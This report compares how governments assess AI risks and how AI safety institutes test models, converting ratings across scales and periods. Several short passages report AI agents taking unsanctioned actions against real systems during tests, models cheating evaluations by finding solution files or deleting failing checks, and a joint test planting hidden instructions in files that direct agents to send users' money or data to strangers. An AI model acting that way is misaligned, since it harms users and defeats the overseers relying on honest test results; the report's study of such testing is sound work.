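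The authority draws its evidence from reported incidents, published research and its own investigations. Before the 2025 parliamentary election, for instance, it investigated the voting advice that chatbots gave. Each edition also examines one field in depth, and the sixth covers recruitment. The authority explains each colour in a sentence or two, without a numerical threshold. It adds that the spread of AI through society demands a higher level of control every year. This is a reasonable approach to a changing technology, but a pillar can drop a category even if nobody has done anything worse than before.

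The Dutch data protection authority expects the true number of incidents affecting mental health to be higher than the visible number. When it presented the report, it also said that AI risks had increased and that organisations often mislabel AI systems as mere algorithms, according to MLex's *Speed up AI Act implementation, Dutch data watchdog urges government* (2026). Such mislabelling would distort any national count of AI systems.

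Parliament uses the reports. In April 2025 the committee for digital affairs asked the government to respond to the February edition. A junior interior minister replied on 21 August, six months after the report, in a letter published as the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). The authority takes about six months to produce a new edition.

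### Australia: an expert survey in place of a register

Australia publishes no national risk assessment, but Good Ancestors, a charity that makes policy recommendations on long-term risks, has tried to supply the AI part of one. It published its *Australian AI Legislation Stress Test*, with Greg Sadler as lead author, on 19 August 2025. The researchers took their method from Britain's national risk assessment, as they explain in *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (The Strategist, 2025).

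In a survey, 64 experts in AI, public policy, cyber security, national security and law assessed five threats. They came from universities, law firms and AI companies, according to Australians for AI Safety's press release *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025). For each threat, the experts judged whether current government measures were adequate, how likely the threat was to cause at least "moderate" harm in Australia within five years, and how severe the harm could be.

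Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), the charity's submission to a government consultation on cyber security, sets out the five levels of the severity scale. Limited harm means 1–8 deaths or a cost below A$20 million. Moderate harm means 9–40 deaths or up to A$200 million, significant harm 41–200 deaths or up to A$2 billion, and severe harm 201–1,000 deaths or up to A$20 billion. Anything beyond that is catastrophic. The table shows the percentage of experts who gave each answer.

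| Threat | At least 55% likely to cause moderate harm or worse | Harm could be significant or worse | Harm could be catastrophic | Current measures inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agents, which make errors or invent results | 71 | 48 | Not given | 78 |
| Unauthorised agents, which pursue goals the user did not set | 47 | 43 | 9 | 80 |
| Misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter | 52 | 67 | 17 | 86 |
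| Access to dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons | 33 | 77 | 42 | 84 |
| Loss of control | 18 | 74 | 54 | 93 |

In an often-quoted result, the experts put the probability of loss of control within five years at 10–20%. Their median rating of its impact was "catastrophic".

The 10–20% is the experts' estimate of the chance that a loss of control would cause at least moderate harm, which could mean nine deaths or a loss of A$20 million. It is not the chance of a catastrophe. For example, an expert who put the chance of at least moderate harm at 15%, and thought one such case in three would kill more than 1,000 people, would put the chance of a catastrophe at 5%. The experts answered separate questions on likelihood and severity, so the survey results do not include an estimate of the chance of a catastrophe.

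The experts also disagreed considerably. Nearly one in five thought that harmful loss of control was at least 55% likely, far above the group's range of 10–20%. A monitor that collected only the group's range would miss this disagreement.

*The Strategist* article compares the likelihood and consequences of losing control of AI with those of a pandemic in the British register. The ratings match, since the Australian experts' estimate of 10–20% falls within Britain's 5–25% band and both impacts are catastrophic. But British officials rate one defined pandemic in which up to half the population falls ill, whereas the Australian experts rated the chance of any harm above a low threshold. A milder pandemic that killed a few dozen people would be much more likely than the British scenario, so in a like-for-like comparison a pandemic would be more likely than losing control of AI.

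The same words also mean different things on the two scales. "Moderate" is the second of five levels in the Australian study and the third in Britain's register, while "significant" is third in Australia and fourth in Britain. *The Strategist* article gives the damage from dangerous capabilities as an annual figure, whereas a British impact score describes a single scenario.

The experts' top policy priority was access to dangerous capabilities, which they considered 40–50% likely to do harm, with a severity of 201–1,000 deaths or A$2–20 billion a year. The middle of each range gives a rough expected toll of 270 deaths (45% of about 600). Loss of control, at 15%, would have the same expected toll if it caused 1,800 deaths. The survey cannot show which threat has the larger expected toll because its highest severity level covers anything above 1,000 deaths.

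There are two reasons to treat the numbers as a first attempt. Good Ancestors campaigns for an Australian AI Act, and experts who agree to take part in such a survey may be more worried than those who do not. The researchers have made their method, threat definitions and scenarios available so that regulators and security agencies can check the design and repeat the exercise.

Repeating the Australian expert estimates would be useful because the evidence has changed since August 2025. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute and two developers published accounts of AI agents that took unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). The institute recorded 19 such events in ten test runs. The Australian experts gave their estimates before these accounts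 were published. By January 2026, Australia was also preparing to launch an AI safety institute, according to Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026).

A larger panel used a much higher threshold for "catastrophic". MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* presents a Delphi survey of 272 international experts, who answered in several rounds and saw a summary of the group's views between rounds. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk if current trends continue. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or a loss of over US$100 billion. The threshold for deaths is a thousand times the Australian one, and the threshold for money is about seven times as high. The panel judged the world as a whole, so its results cannot fill a gap in any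 one country's register.

### Who writes the assessment elsewhere

Other countries divide the work so differently that a monitor might not know which document to request. The OECD's *Managing Emerging Critical Risks* compares Ireland, Israel, Korea and the United States.

Ireland has two national risk assessments. The prime minister's department writes one every year on strategic risks, with public consultation, and the Department of Defence writes the other every three years on security and emergencies. A 2013 EU decision requires every member state to produce a risk assessment at least every three years, but it does not set a common treatment of AI. A slow change caused by AI would fit the prime minister's document, and an AI-assisted attack would fit the defence one. This is similar to the British division between chronic and acute risks.

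In Israel, the National Emergency Management Authority combines the threat assessments of several agencies into one document, which the cabinet approves and which binds all ministries. Korea set up a centre for emerging risks after the crowd disaster in Itaewon, Seoul, in 2022. The centre searches large data sets for new hazards, a committee classifies them, and the centre reports twice a year. That schedule would suit AI better than a three-year cycle.

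The United States has no equivalent national register. The OECD found that no single office within the Department of Homeland Security is responsible for assessing risks comprehensively, and that each part of the department assesses the risks related to its own mission. Schwab and colleagues note that most of the leading general-purpose models come from the United States and China. Anyone who relied on national registers to monitor AI risk would therefore have no single document from one of the two countries where developers make most of the decisions about these models.

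### Where AI has its own entry

The documents differ in who wrote them, what they rate and how AI comes into them.

| Document | Author | What it rates | Scale | AI's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK register, 2026 | Government departments | 95 acute scenarios | Likelihood and impact, 1–5 | Worsens other risks |
| UK chronic analysis, 2025 | Cabinet Office and Government Office for Science | 26 long-term pressures | None | Its own entry |
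| Dutch report, February 2026 | Data protection authority | Nine aspects of control | Four colours | The whole subject |
| Australian survey, 2025 | Charity with 64 experts | Five AI threats | Probability and levels of harm | The whole subject |

Of these, only the charity's survey lists AI threats separately and scores both their likelihood and their impact. The British government scores acute events and treats AI as a factor in them, but it gives no score in its separate entries on AI. The Dutch authority assesses only AI, but it scores how well the country controls it.

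Britain's decision not to include an acute entry for loss of control of AI is a substantial judgement, whatever the reasons for it. Low probability cannot be the reason, because the register has several entries in its band for events with a probability below 0.2%. If British officials accepted the Australian answers as they stand, the risk would score 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact. Only the pandemic and the failure of water infrastructure have those scores in the 2026 register.

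One possible reason is that the method needs a scenario specific enough for planners to use, including the number of casualties and the services that would fail. Nobody has yet seen a large-scale loss of control over AI, so any such scenario would be partly guesswork. The pandemic entry is also partly guesswork, though, since officials chose a figure for an unknown pathogen so that hospitals and local authorities could prepare.

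Plans for consequences that many risks share may already cover the damage from an AI incident, such as a blackout or a failure of payment systems. They would help less with stopping the cause, which might require officials to reach a developer abroad within hours, have copies of a model shut down in several countries, or cut off its access to computing power. Those steps differ from the response to a flood or a conventional cyber attack, and departments would have reason to rehearse them only if an official document described the event.

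## Putting national ratings on a common scale

Governments describe AI threats in very different documents, so anyone comparing two ratings has to convert them first. The converted ratings have to cover the same scenario and period, use the same likelihood scale and measure of impact, and treat existing safeguards in the same way.

Country A has 5 million residents, and its register gives a 20% chance that an AI-assisted attack on hospitals will kill at least 10 people within five years. Its officials did not account for the hospitals' backup systems. Country B has 60 million residents, and its register gives a 4% chance that such an attack will kill at least 100 people within two years. Its officials did account for backup systems. Suppose that one in four of the attacks in A's estimate would kill at least 100 people, and that backup systems would prevent a third of those.

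| Adjustment | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance as published | 20% | 4% |
| Same scenario: at least 100 deaths | 5% | 4% |
| Same period: two years | 2.0% | 4% |
| Same treatment of safeguards: backup systems count | 1.4% | 4% |
| Score on Britain's likelihood scale | 3 | 3 |
| 100 deaths, per million residents | 20 | 1.7 |

Before the adjustments, the attack seems five times as likely in A as in B. After them, it is three times as likely in B as in A, although Britain's five-point scale would not show the difference. If the attack killed exactly 100 people, the expected toll, shown in the last row, would be 0.27 deaths per million residents in A and 0.07 in B, so a resident of A would be in more danger even though the attack is less likely there.

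### The scenario

Britain had to make risks comparable within its own government, where each department describes the risks it is responsible for. According to guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials asked every department for a reasonable worst case, so that they would not compare the best case for one risk with the worst case for another. They also asked departments to support each scenario with evidence such as intelligence reports, data sets or past events.

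Two national registers can both have an entry called "cyber attack on health services" even though one describes a single hospital losing its records for a week and the other describes a national shutdown. To match such entries, a monitor needs to know at least the cause, the systems affected, the geographical spread and the minimum harm for each. If the minimum harm differs, as it does here, someone also has to estimate what share of the smaller events would become large ones. For AI that share is often a guess, which makes this the least reliable adjustment.

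### The period

The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments* defines likelihood as the chance that the worst-case scenario will happen at least once in the assessment period. Analysts can convert such a rating to a period of a different length if the yearly chance stays the same.

Call the yearly chance q. The chance that nothing happens in one year is 1 − q, and the chance that nothing happens in T years is (1 − q)^T. That must equal 1 − P(T), where P(T) is the published chance over T years. It follows that 1 − q = (1 − P(T))^(1/T). Raising this to the power t gives the chance that nothing happens in t years, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the formula:

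P(t) = 1 − (1 − P(T))^(t/T)

For example, the Australian experts' estimate of a 10–20% chance of harmful loss of control over AI within five years converts to a two-year chance of 4.1% (1 − 0.9^0.4) to 8.5% (1 − 0.8^0.4).

Britain's scale has a boundary at 5%, so the converted range falls partly in score 3 and partly in score 4. Britain uses a two-year period only for malicious acts, so the conversion would be needed only if British officials treated loss of control as malicious, for instance because someone had stolen a model and released it. If they treated it as an accident, the 10–20% would need no conversion and would score 4.

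A simpler method is to take two fifths of the five-year figure, which gives 4% and 8% here. This works well only for small probabilities. Scaling a 60% chance over two years up to five years in the same way would give 150%, whereas the formula gives 90%.

### The likelihood scale

The same formula shows that Britain's scores are not fully comparable with each other. The table converts the bands for malicious acts from a two-year period to a five-year one.

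| Score | Malicious act, over two years | The same act, over five years | Accident or natural hazard, over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Below 0.5% | Below 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 0.5–2.5% | 0.2–1% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 2.5–12% | 1–5% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 12–51% | 5–25% |
| 5 | Above 25% | Above 51% | Above 25% |

A cyber attack with a score of 4 is therefore roughly twice as likely over five years as an accidental IT failure with the same score, if both are in the same part of the band. A foreign reader who compared the scores directly would wrongly treat the two risks as equally likely.

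Verbal ratings are even less reliable for comparison than numerical scores. The UK Government's guide to the 2026 register labels the 5–25% likelihood band "High", while Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes the same band as "highly unlikely". Both labels make sense in context, since a 5–25% chance is high for a national disaster and low for an everyday event, so a monitor should ask for the percentage.

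Some national ratings have no percentage. In the Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection's *Disasters and Emergencies in Switzerland 2025*, experts estimated likelihood only for hazards without malicious intent. They rated deliberate acts by plausibility, which combines a possible attacker's intent and ability with the technical and organisational feasibility of the attack. Because plausibility is not a percentage, a monitor could compare how Switzerland and Britain rank their cyber threats but could not convert a Swiss plausibility rating into a British score without new estimates from Swiss experts. Many of the AI threats that worry governments are deliberate, so this gap would affect a large part of any comparison.

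### The measure of impact

A hundred deaths are 20 per million in a country of 5 million people and 1.7 per million in a country of 60 million. The rate is better for judging how far an event would strain a country's hospitals and emergency services, while the total is more useful for deciding where international help would save the most lives. A register that sets its levels by fixed numbers of deaths is using the total. This matters most for small countries, where an event can be a national disaster and still get a modest score.

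Two national scales can use the same death limit but differ relative to population. Infosecurity Magazine reports that a "moderate" impact in Britain's 2026 register can mean up to 200 deaths, which is also the upper limit of the third level in the Australian study. That would be about three deaths per million people in Britain and seven per million in Australia.

Countries also have to combine different kinds of harm into one score. Britain bases the score mainly on the most severe consequences. If a blackout scored 5 for essential services and 1 in each of the other six categories, a country that averaged the seven would give it 1.6. Countries may also count different harms. Britain includes damage to its foreign relations, violations of international law and displacement of people abroad. A country that counted only harm at home would give a lower score to an AI-assisted attack on an ally.

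### Existing safeguards

An estimate of inherent risk leaves out a country's defences, and an estimate of mitigated or residual risk includes them. For example, New Orleans has a high chance of flooding and has spent heavily on levees, while Washington has a very small chance and spends little. New Orleans has a much higher inherent risk, but the gap shrinks when the comparison includes the levees. If a flood did reach both cities, Washington would be less prepared.

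Experts rating an AI risk can assume that a developer's safeguards work, that criminals will get past them, or that there are none. The choice matters particularly for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards. A country whose experts assumed working safeguards would report a lower risk than a neighbour whose experts assumed none, even if both had the same models and defences. Converting between the two ratings requires an estimate of how much harm the safeguards prevent. The safest approach is to ask each government for both ratings.

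### Why a constant yearly chance is doubtful for AI

A constant yearly chance is a fair approximation for an earthquake, because the fault changes little in five years. AI models and the number of people using them change considerably in that time. Jackson and colleagues make a similar point about established methods for quantifying cyber risk. Analysts designed these methods for human attackers with fairly stable characteristics, so the methods cannot represent abilities that improve rapidly and make weaknesses easier to exploit.

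Converting a probability to a different time period can give very different results if the risk changes from year to year. The calculation uses a rate that can rise or fall instead of a fixed yearly chance. If H is the rate added up over the whole period, the chance of at least one event is 1 − e^(−H), so a 20% chance over five years means that H is 0.223. If the rate doubles every year, the five years contribute to H in the proportions 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The first two years then contribute 3/31 of H, or 0.0216, and the chance of an event in those years is 2.1%. If the rate halves every year, perhaps because safeguards improve, the first two years contribute 24/31 of H, and the chance is 15.9%.

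| Rate over the five years | Chance in the first two years | British score if malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 1.0–2.1% | 3 |
| Stays constant | 4.1–8.5% | 3 or 4 |
| Halves every year | 7.8–15.9% | 4 |

All three rows are consistent with the Australian experts' 10–20% over five years, so a monitor cannot use the formula to determine which British score is right. The estimate also depends on when the period starts. Good Ancestors published the Australian estimates in August 2025 and Britain published its register in July 2026, so a British two-year window would cover roughly the second and third years of the Australian period. If the rate doubles every year, the chance for those two years would be 2.0–4.2%.

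The rate may also change in steps, which no smooth curve describes well. If a developer releases the weights of a dangerous model, the danger can jump that day and stay higher, since nobody can recall the copies. Experts could instead estimate the chance over two years and over five years separately, which would add one question to a survey and remove the need for the formula.

### Counting risks in Europe

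The OECD's *National Risk Assessments* (2018) is the broadest comparison of how governments assess national risks. It covers twenty member countries, describing features of their methods, such as the categories of impact they use, and includes chapters on individual countries. It focuses on how governments organise their assessments and use the results in policy. This helps a monitor interpret the assessments, but the report does not put their ratings on one scale. *National Risk Assessments*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), summarises the OECD's evidence as showing that such assessments take many forms. A few include military risks.

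The European Union has gone further by requiring its members to report. In November 2009 the member states asked the European Commission for guidelines that would make their assessments more comparable, and the Commission published non-binding guidelines in 2010. The first overview of results, due by the end of 2012, came out in 2014 and included assessments from only 18 countries. A 2013 decision requires members to carry out an assessment every three years and to send the Commission a summary, the first of which was due by December 2015. States could withhold anything that touched on their essential security interests.

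The second overview, in 2017, drew on all 28 EU members and three other countries, but its tables of methods had many gaps because some countries had sent too little material. Pursiainen and Rød (2021), who recount this history in *National disaster risk assessments in Europe*, also tested whether the effort worked. They looked for assessments that outsiders could read and found eight, from Denmark, Finland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Sweden and Britain. They scored how far each one met the Commission's guidelines and the international standard behind them, ISO 31000, on a four-point scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved".

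The results for the definition of risk were mixed. Finland's 2019 edition scored "not achieved" for a clear definition, and Italy's 2018 edition scored "not achieved" for covering all kinds of hazard. Most of the eight countries' assessments mentioned cross-border dangers, but usually only indirectly, and comprehensive assessments of them were missing. Pursiainen and Rød call their scoring subjective and think published assessments are probably better than average, so the other 23 countries may be harder to compare than these eight.

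The European Commission avoided the problem of ratings by working mostly with lists of risks. Its *Overview of natural and man-made disaster risks the European Union may face* (2017) concentrates on 11 risks from the national assessments, though the Commission added that the overview was not itself a European assessment. Its *Second update on Preventing and managing disaster risk in Europe* (2025) has an annex counting how many countries named each risk in four rounds of reports.

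| Risk | 2015 | 2018 | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floods | 30 of 34 | 30 of 34 | 32 of 33 | 32 of 37 |
| Drought and water scarcity | 12 of 34 | 15 of 34 | 27 of 33 | 29 of 37 |
| Cyber threats | 23 of 34 | 24 of 34 | 18 of 33 | 19 of 37 |

Counting the countries that name each risk takes little work and needs no common scale, but the trends are hard to interpret. The share of countries that named floods fell from 97% in 2020 to 86% in 2023, although the number stayed at 32, because the group of countries had grown. The newer participants included Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Moldova and Ukraine. Mentions of drought almost doubled between 2018 and 2020. Europe had dry summers in those years, but the Commission also issued a new template of questions in 2019, which may have prompted more countries to name drought.

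The cyber figures are even stranger, since few people would argue that cyber threats became less important after 2018. The annex has the same counts for animal and plant diseases in 2015, 2018 and 2020, so someone may have copied one set of numbers into the wrong place. AI is not among the annex's 18 headings. If the Commission added it, the first count would probably depend on how many countries had noticed the new heading.

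### Comparing ratings of the same event

*National risk assessments of cross-border risks*, a study by the Center for Security Studies in Zurich, compared how nine European countries and the reinsurer Swiss Re assessed a pandemic, an electricity shortage, a nuclear accident, severe space weather and a volcanic eruption. The estimates of likelihood and impact differed noticeably, although the countries' real risks from these hazards are correlated.

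This is a useful test for AI because the same solar storm or pandemic would reach many countries at once, as a new AI model does. Some differences in impact make sense, since power grids and hospitals vary. Large differences in the rated likelihood of a pandemic are harder to justify among European neighbours, and differences in method probably explain a good part of them. Nick Wilson and a co-author similarly criticise national assessments in general because the ranking of risks depends on basic assumptions that governments do not always state clearly.

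The closest precedent for a worldwide duty to assess risk is in the rules against money laundering. Since 2012 the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets those rules internationally, has required countries to show that they understand their risks. *National Assessments of Money Laundering Risks* (Ferwerda and Reuter, 2022), published by the World Bank, compares the concepts, data, methods and outputs of 11 assessments that Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, Switzerland, Britain and the United States had published before 2020. Ferwerda and Reuter also interviewed people who had worked on five of the assessments. They chose countries with important financial sectors and capable regulators, where they expected to find the best work.

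The eight countries used the FATF's terms "threat" and "vulnerability" but defined them differently. Canada defined a threat as a person or group that intends to launder money, while Singapore treated particular crimes as threats. Canada, Italy, the Netherlands and Britain relied mainly on expert opinion. Switzerland mostly analysed reports of suspicious transactions, and the United States drew on 5,000 closed cases. Only the Netherlands described its method in full.

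Canada labelled 16 of 27 sectors and products as high risk, and Britain labelled 3 of 12. Ferwerda and Reuter conclude that these results cannot be compared. No country defined "high risk", and countries showed no sign of having agreed on the label. Canada's ratings also covered only inherent risk, which is the risk before any controls. Comparing the shares alone could mislead a reader into thinking that Canada's financial system was more than twice as exposed to criminals as Britain's.

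The countries also treated disagreement among experts differently, so the same expert opinions could produce very different ratings. The Dutch took the average, the Canadian officials listened to the arguments and chose an answer themselves, and the Italians required their experts to reach a consensus. If four experts put a risk at 5% and one puts it at 80%, the Dutch method gives 20%. The Canadian method could give 5% or 80%, and the Italian result would depend on which experts persuaded the others.

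Ferwerda and Reuter conclude in the abstract of the journal version, *National assessments of money laundering risks*, that none of the eight showed more than minimal competence at risk assessment. That is harsh, since most of the countries were making a first attempt, and the World Bank's foreword to the 2022 study notes that its own technical teams differ with Ferwerda and Reuter on how to define and analyse these risks. The FATF had also asked only for a picture of the relative risks within each country, and officials told them that it did not want to help anyone produce a league table. The Basel Institute on Governance has still published one every year since 2014, covering 146 countries. A body that collected AI ratings should expect someone to rank countries by them, whatever warnings it attached.

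Money launderers move to wherever controls are weakest, so stricter rules in Luxembourg could increase the threat to Switzerland. Similarly, better defences in one country's hospitals might lead attackers who use AI to choose another country's. A monitor that compared a 2025 rating from one country with a 2027 rating from another could miss this, because each country's risk depends partly on what the other has done since.

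### Ways to make ratings easier to compare

The most direct remedy is for every government to rate the same reference scenarios. The monitor would write, for example, a one-page account of an AI-assisted attack that shuts 20 hospitals for ten days. Each government would then estimate how likely such an attack is over two and five years, with and without current safeguards. This would settle most of the five adjustments before anyone gave a number. The approach suits AI because the same models are available in many countries. But a few fixed scenarios will miss a country's particular problems and go out of date as models change.

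A set of scenarios could also include an event with a known frequency. A once-in-100-years flood, for example, has a 4.9% chance of happening within five years. If a national panel puts it at 10%, the monitor learns that the panel tends to give high answers and can interpret its AI estimates accordingly. The correction would be rough, since people who overestimate flood risks do not necessarily overestimate AI risks.

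Another remedy is to have the same experts rate several countries. Suppose country A's panel gives a 20% chance of an event and country B's gives 5%, but experts who know both countries give 10% for each. The fourfold gap then probably reflects differences between the panels rather than between the countries' risks. Outside experts will know less about local defences, so they would work best as a check on the national panels.

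The mix of professions has to match too. Ferwerda and Reuter point out that police who investigate drug crime may name banks as the riskiest sector because they see the cash go there, while regulators may name lawyers, who report few suspicious cases. Panels of software engineers and emergency planners would probably differ in a similar way when rating AI risks.

A single assessment covering several countries avoids the need to convert national ratings. PreventionWeb's *Analysis of risks Europe is facing* describes one such report, which examined 47 risks for the EU as a whole using reports from EU institutions and scientific publications. The entries are comparable with each other because one team assessed them all with one method. However, a central team lacks much of what national officials know, including the secret evidence behind many ratings of malicious threats.

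Governments could also publish how uncertain they are. According to the IRGC's *Country Risk* (2018), Canada's experts rated their confidence on a five-point scale that reflected how much information they had. A low confidence score is a reason to give a rating less weight, but a range also shows how large the error could be. If A's estimate is 3–15% and B's is 5–25%, the ranges overlap, so a monitor should not rank them. Jackson and colleagues describe a method for AI by Wisakanto and colleagues that produces bands of risk and records the assumptions and uncertainty behind them. Another country could use that record to see why its own band differs.

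Individual answers are better still, because converting an average to a different time period distorts it. Suppose that two of ten experts put a risk at 70% over five years and the other eight put it at 7.5%. The average is 20%, which converts to 8.5% over two years. Converting each answer first and then averaging gives 10.1%. Both results score 4 on Britain's scale, but near a boundary between scores, the order of these steps could change the score.

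### Differences that a common scale should keep

Critics can object that a single scale treats legitimate differences between countries as errors. Countries differ in how much they use AI and what they most want to protect. *A better foundation for national security* (Lidén, 2023), a study of the ethics of Nordic risk assessments, describes the wish to analyse every major risk to a country together as a modernist dream of securing society by managing risks in advance. An international scale would take that ambition further and could make choices look technical when voters might make them differently.

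The objection is weaker for exposure, because countries that use the same scenarios and time periods can still report different risks. Matching these removes the differences that come from method, so real differences in AI use or hospital quality are easier to see.

Values are harder to standardize, because a single impact score needs a rule for weighing one kind of harm against another. Suppose one AI failure would cause 100 deaths and €200 million in damage, and another would cause 10 deaths and €600 million. If a government counts each death as €2 million in damage, the totals are €400 million and €620 million, and the second failure is worse. At €10 million per death, the totals are €1.2 billion and €700 million, and the first is worse. An international scale with fixed weights would impose one of these rankings on every government.

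A monitor can avoid most of this by publishing estimates of deaths, financial losses and days without essential services separately, in total and per head, and letting governments apply their own weights. Countries may also accept different levels of risk, which Ferwerda and Reuter suggest is one possible reason the United States called its defences against money laundering robust. Risk tolerance belongs in the decision about what to do, and a government can set it after seeing a comparable estimate.

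That separation works for harms that countries count in similar ways, but not where governments disagree about whether something is a harm at all. One state may count AI-generated criticism of its leaders as disinformation, while another may count the removal of that criticism as the harm. No conversion formula can reconcile those two entries, so a monitor would do better to print both definitions than to give them a common score.

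## Government tests of AI models and why their results differ

Tests of AI models should be easier to compare than risk ratings, because two governments can test the same model. In late 2024, Britain, Singapore and the United States each gave Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available model from Meta, the same reading questions. The model scored 73.3 for the British team, 77.5 for the Singaporean team and 82.7 for the American team. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* attributes the gap to the teams' different prompts.

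### How an institute tests a model

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published in December 2025, describes a wide range of test tasks. Question sets and small hacking puzzles are the simplest, since software can mark them. In harder tasks, a model has to write a full laboratory procedure, which AI graders score against a rubric, or work its way through a simulated computer network. The institute also studies how people perform with AI models. In one study, non-experts who used them had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable procedure for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A quiz score doesn't measure this effect on people, even when the quiz covers the same danger.

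Testers then need access to the model. UK AISI reaches most models through the developer's programming interface, sometimes before the public launch and sometimes with different safeguards from those in the public version. Testing with the safeguards on shows what an ordinary user could get from the model, while testing with them off shows what someone could get after removing them. UK AISI often cannot retrain a model for a dangerous task, as a determined criminal might, so it warns that its results may understate what the model can do.

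Even the model's name may not identify exactly what the institute tested. Several companies may host the same open model, and some limit how much text it can read at once or compress it to save money. These versions can differ materially in ability, according to *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, the international network of testing institutes. NAAIMES therefore advises testers to record the host and compare their early results with published scores.

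Test results also depend on the tools and instructions a model is given. Testers often wrap a model in software called a scaffold, which lets it run code, search files or split a problem into steps. On a well-known set of programming tasks, UK AISI found that the best scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40% in late 2024.

Scoring is simple when a task has one right answer. For other tasks, institutes use human graders or a second AI model as a judge, and the two often disagree. Models can also cheat, for example by finding a solution file a tester left in the system or by deleting a check that their code fails. UK AISI's blog index, *Updates on AISI's work*, includes a July 2026 finding of cheating in all of the institute's cyber capability tests. A team that reads the transcripts and removes those successes will report a lower score than a team that counts them.

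Finally, a model's relative score depends on the people it is compared with. UK AISI gave its biology questions to people with doctorates or equivalent experience, who got 38% right. The best model in 2025 did about 60% better, or roughly 61% right. If the institute had recruited stronger specialists who scored 50%, the model would have done only 22% better than them with the same answers.

An invented example shows how much these choices can change a result. A model attempts 100 hacking tasks ten times each. It solves 20 tasks every time, 40 in an average of three attempts out of ten, and 40 never.

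| What the test team decides | Score |
|---|---|
| Average the success rate over all attempts | 32% |
| Count a task as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeds | 59% |
| Count a task as solved if at least six of the ten attempts succeed | 22% |
| Average, with a computing limit that cuts off half the successes on the 40 harder tasks | 26% |
| Average, with safeguards on, so that the model refuses a quarter of each kind of task | 24% |
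| Average, with a checker that rejects one correct answer in eight because of its format | 28% |

If human experts solve 40% of the tasks, the model is better than the experts under the second rule and worse under the other five. The right rule depends on the use. The relevant figure is 59% for an attacker who can retry cheaply and needs only one success, and 22% for a hospital that wants the model to find the hospital's weak points reliably. Two institutes that kept records of every attempt could calculate both figures, but a reader with only the two headline scores could not convert one into the other.

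### Joint tests by the international network

The institutes in the network have tried to find such differences by testing models together. The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States; China is not a member. In December 2025 the network changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

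The network has published three joint exercises. Korea AISI, the South Korean institute, lists the models used in the first two, but the report on the 2025 agent test does not name its models.

| Exercise | Models | Tasks | Languages | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading, general knowledge | 14, for general knowledge only | Britain, Singapore, United States |
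| Language and cyber exercise, February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Harmful requests, cyber tasks | 10 | Singapore for all languages; Australia ran tests of its own |
| Agent test, July 2025 | Two for fraud and data leaks, two for cyber | Fraud, data leaks, hacking puzzles | 9, for fraud and data leaks only | Singapore for fraud and leaks; Britain, the EU and Australia for cyber |

In the pilot, the three teams also gave Llama a set of school maths problems, along with eight worked examples, and asked it to write out its reasoning. Llama scored 94.8% in the British test, 96.4% in the American and 89.9% in the Singaporean. The teams then shared their code and read the transcripts together. They found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and had used different software to pick out its final answer. Correcting these differences raised Singapore's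 score to 96.2%. The British and American results still differ by more than their margins of error (0.6 and 0.5 points), but by too little to matter for most purposes.

The results on the reading questions were harder to reconcile because the teams had deliberately tested the model in different ways. Britain and Singapore gave it basic instructions, and Singapore added four worked examples. The American team asked for written reasoning and spent extra time improving its instructions. The model scored 9.4 points higher in the American test than in the British one, but the British team reported a margin of only 0.4 points and the American team 0.3. Those margins are far too small to cover the effect of a different prompt, so the British result on its own would have seemed much more certain than it was.

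The network chose easy, well-known tests because the pilot was meant to compare methods. The gaps might be larger or smaller on the tests that governments care about most, such as whether a model will help with weapons. The pilot is still the best evidence on how far official testers agree, because in later exercises they mostly divided the work instead of repeating it.

In the February 2025 language exercise, Singapore ran every language test on its own platform, and its partners checked the answers in their languages. Using one team and one set-up makes the languages easier to compare with each other, but it cannot show whether a second institute would have obtained the same scores. The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), has separate sections on nine languages besides English, including Cantonese and Telugu. In its summary of the lessons,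 Korea AISI mentions subjective scoring, imperfect translation and the limits of automatic marking.

### The 2025 test of AI agents

Because AI agents use tools, testers have to judge the agents' actions as well as their writing. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks that the institutes translated from English into eight languages, and 132 simulated tools such as file readers and payment functions. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent, but the agent had to read a file containing a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. A few were vague requests that a careless agent might handle dangerously.

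Human graders decided whether each agent had acted safely. The larger model passed 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and averaged 46%. The smaller one passed 14% to 35% and averaged 23%. Scores were slightly higher in English overall, but not for both models or for every kind of task. Each score came from one attempt at each of 156 tasks, so a score of 46% has a margin of error of about eight points in either direction from chance alone. Most gaps between languages with neighbouring scores are too small to interpret.

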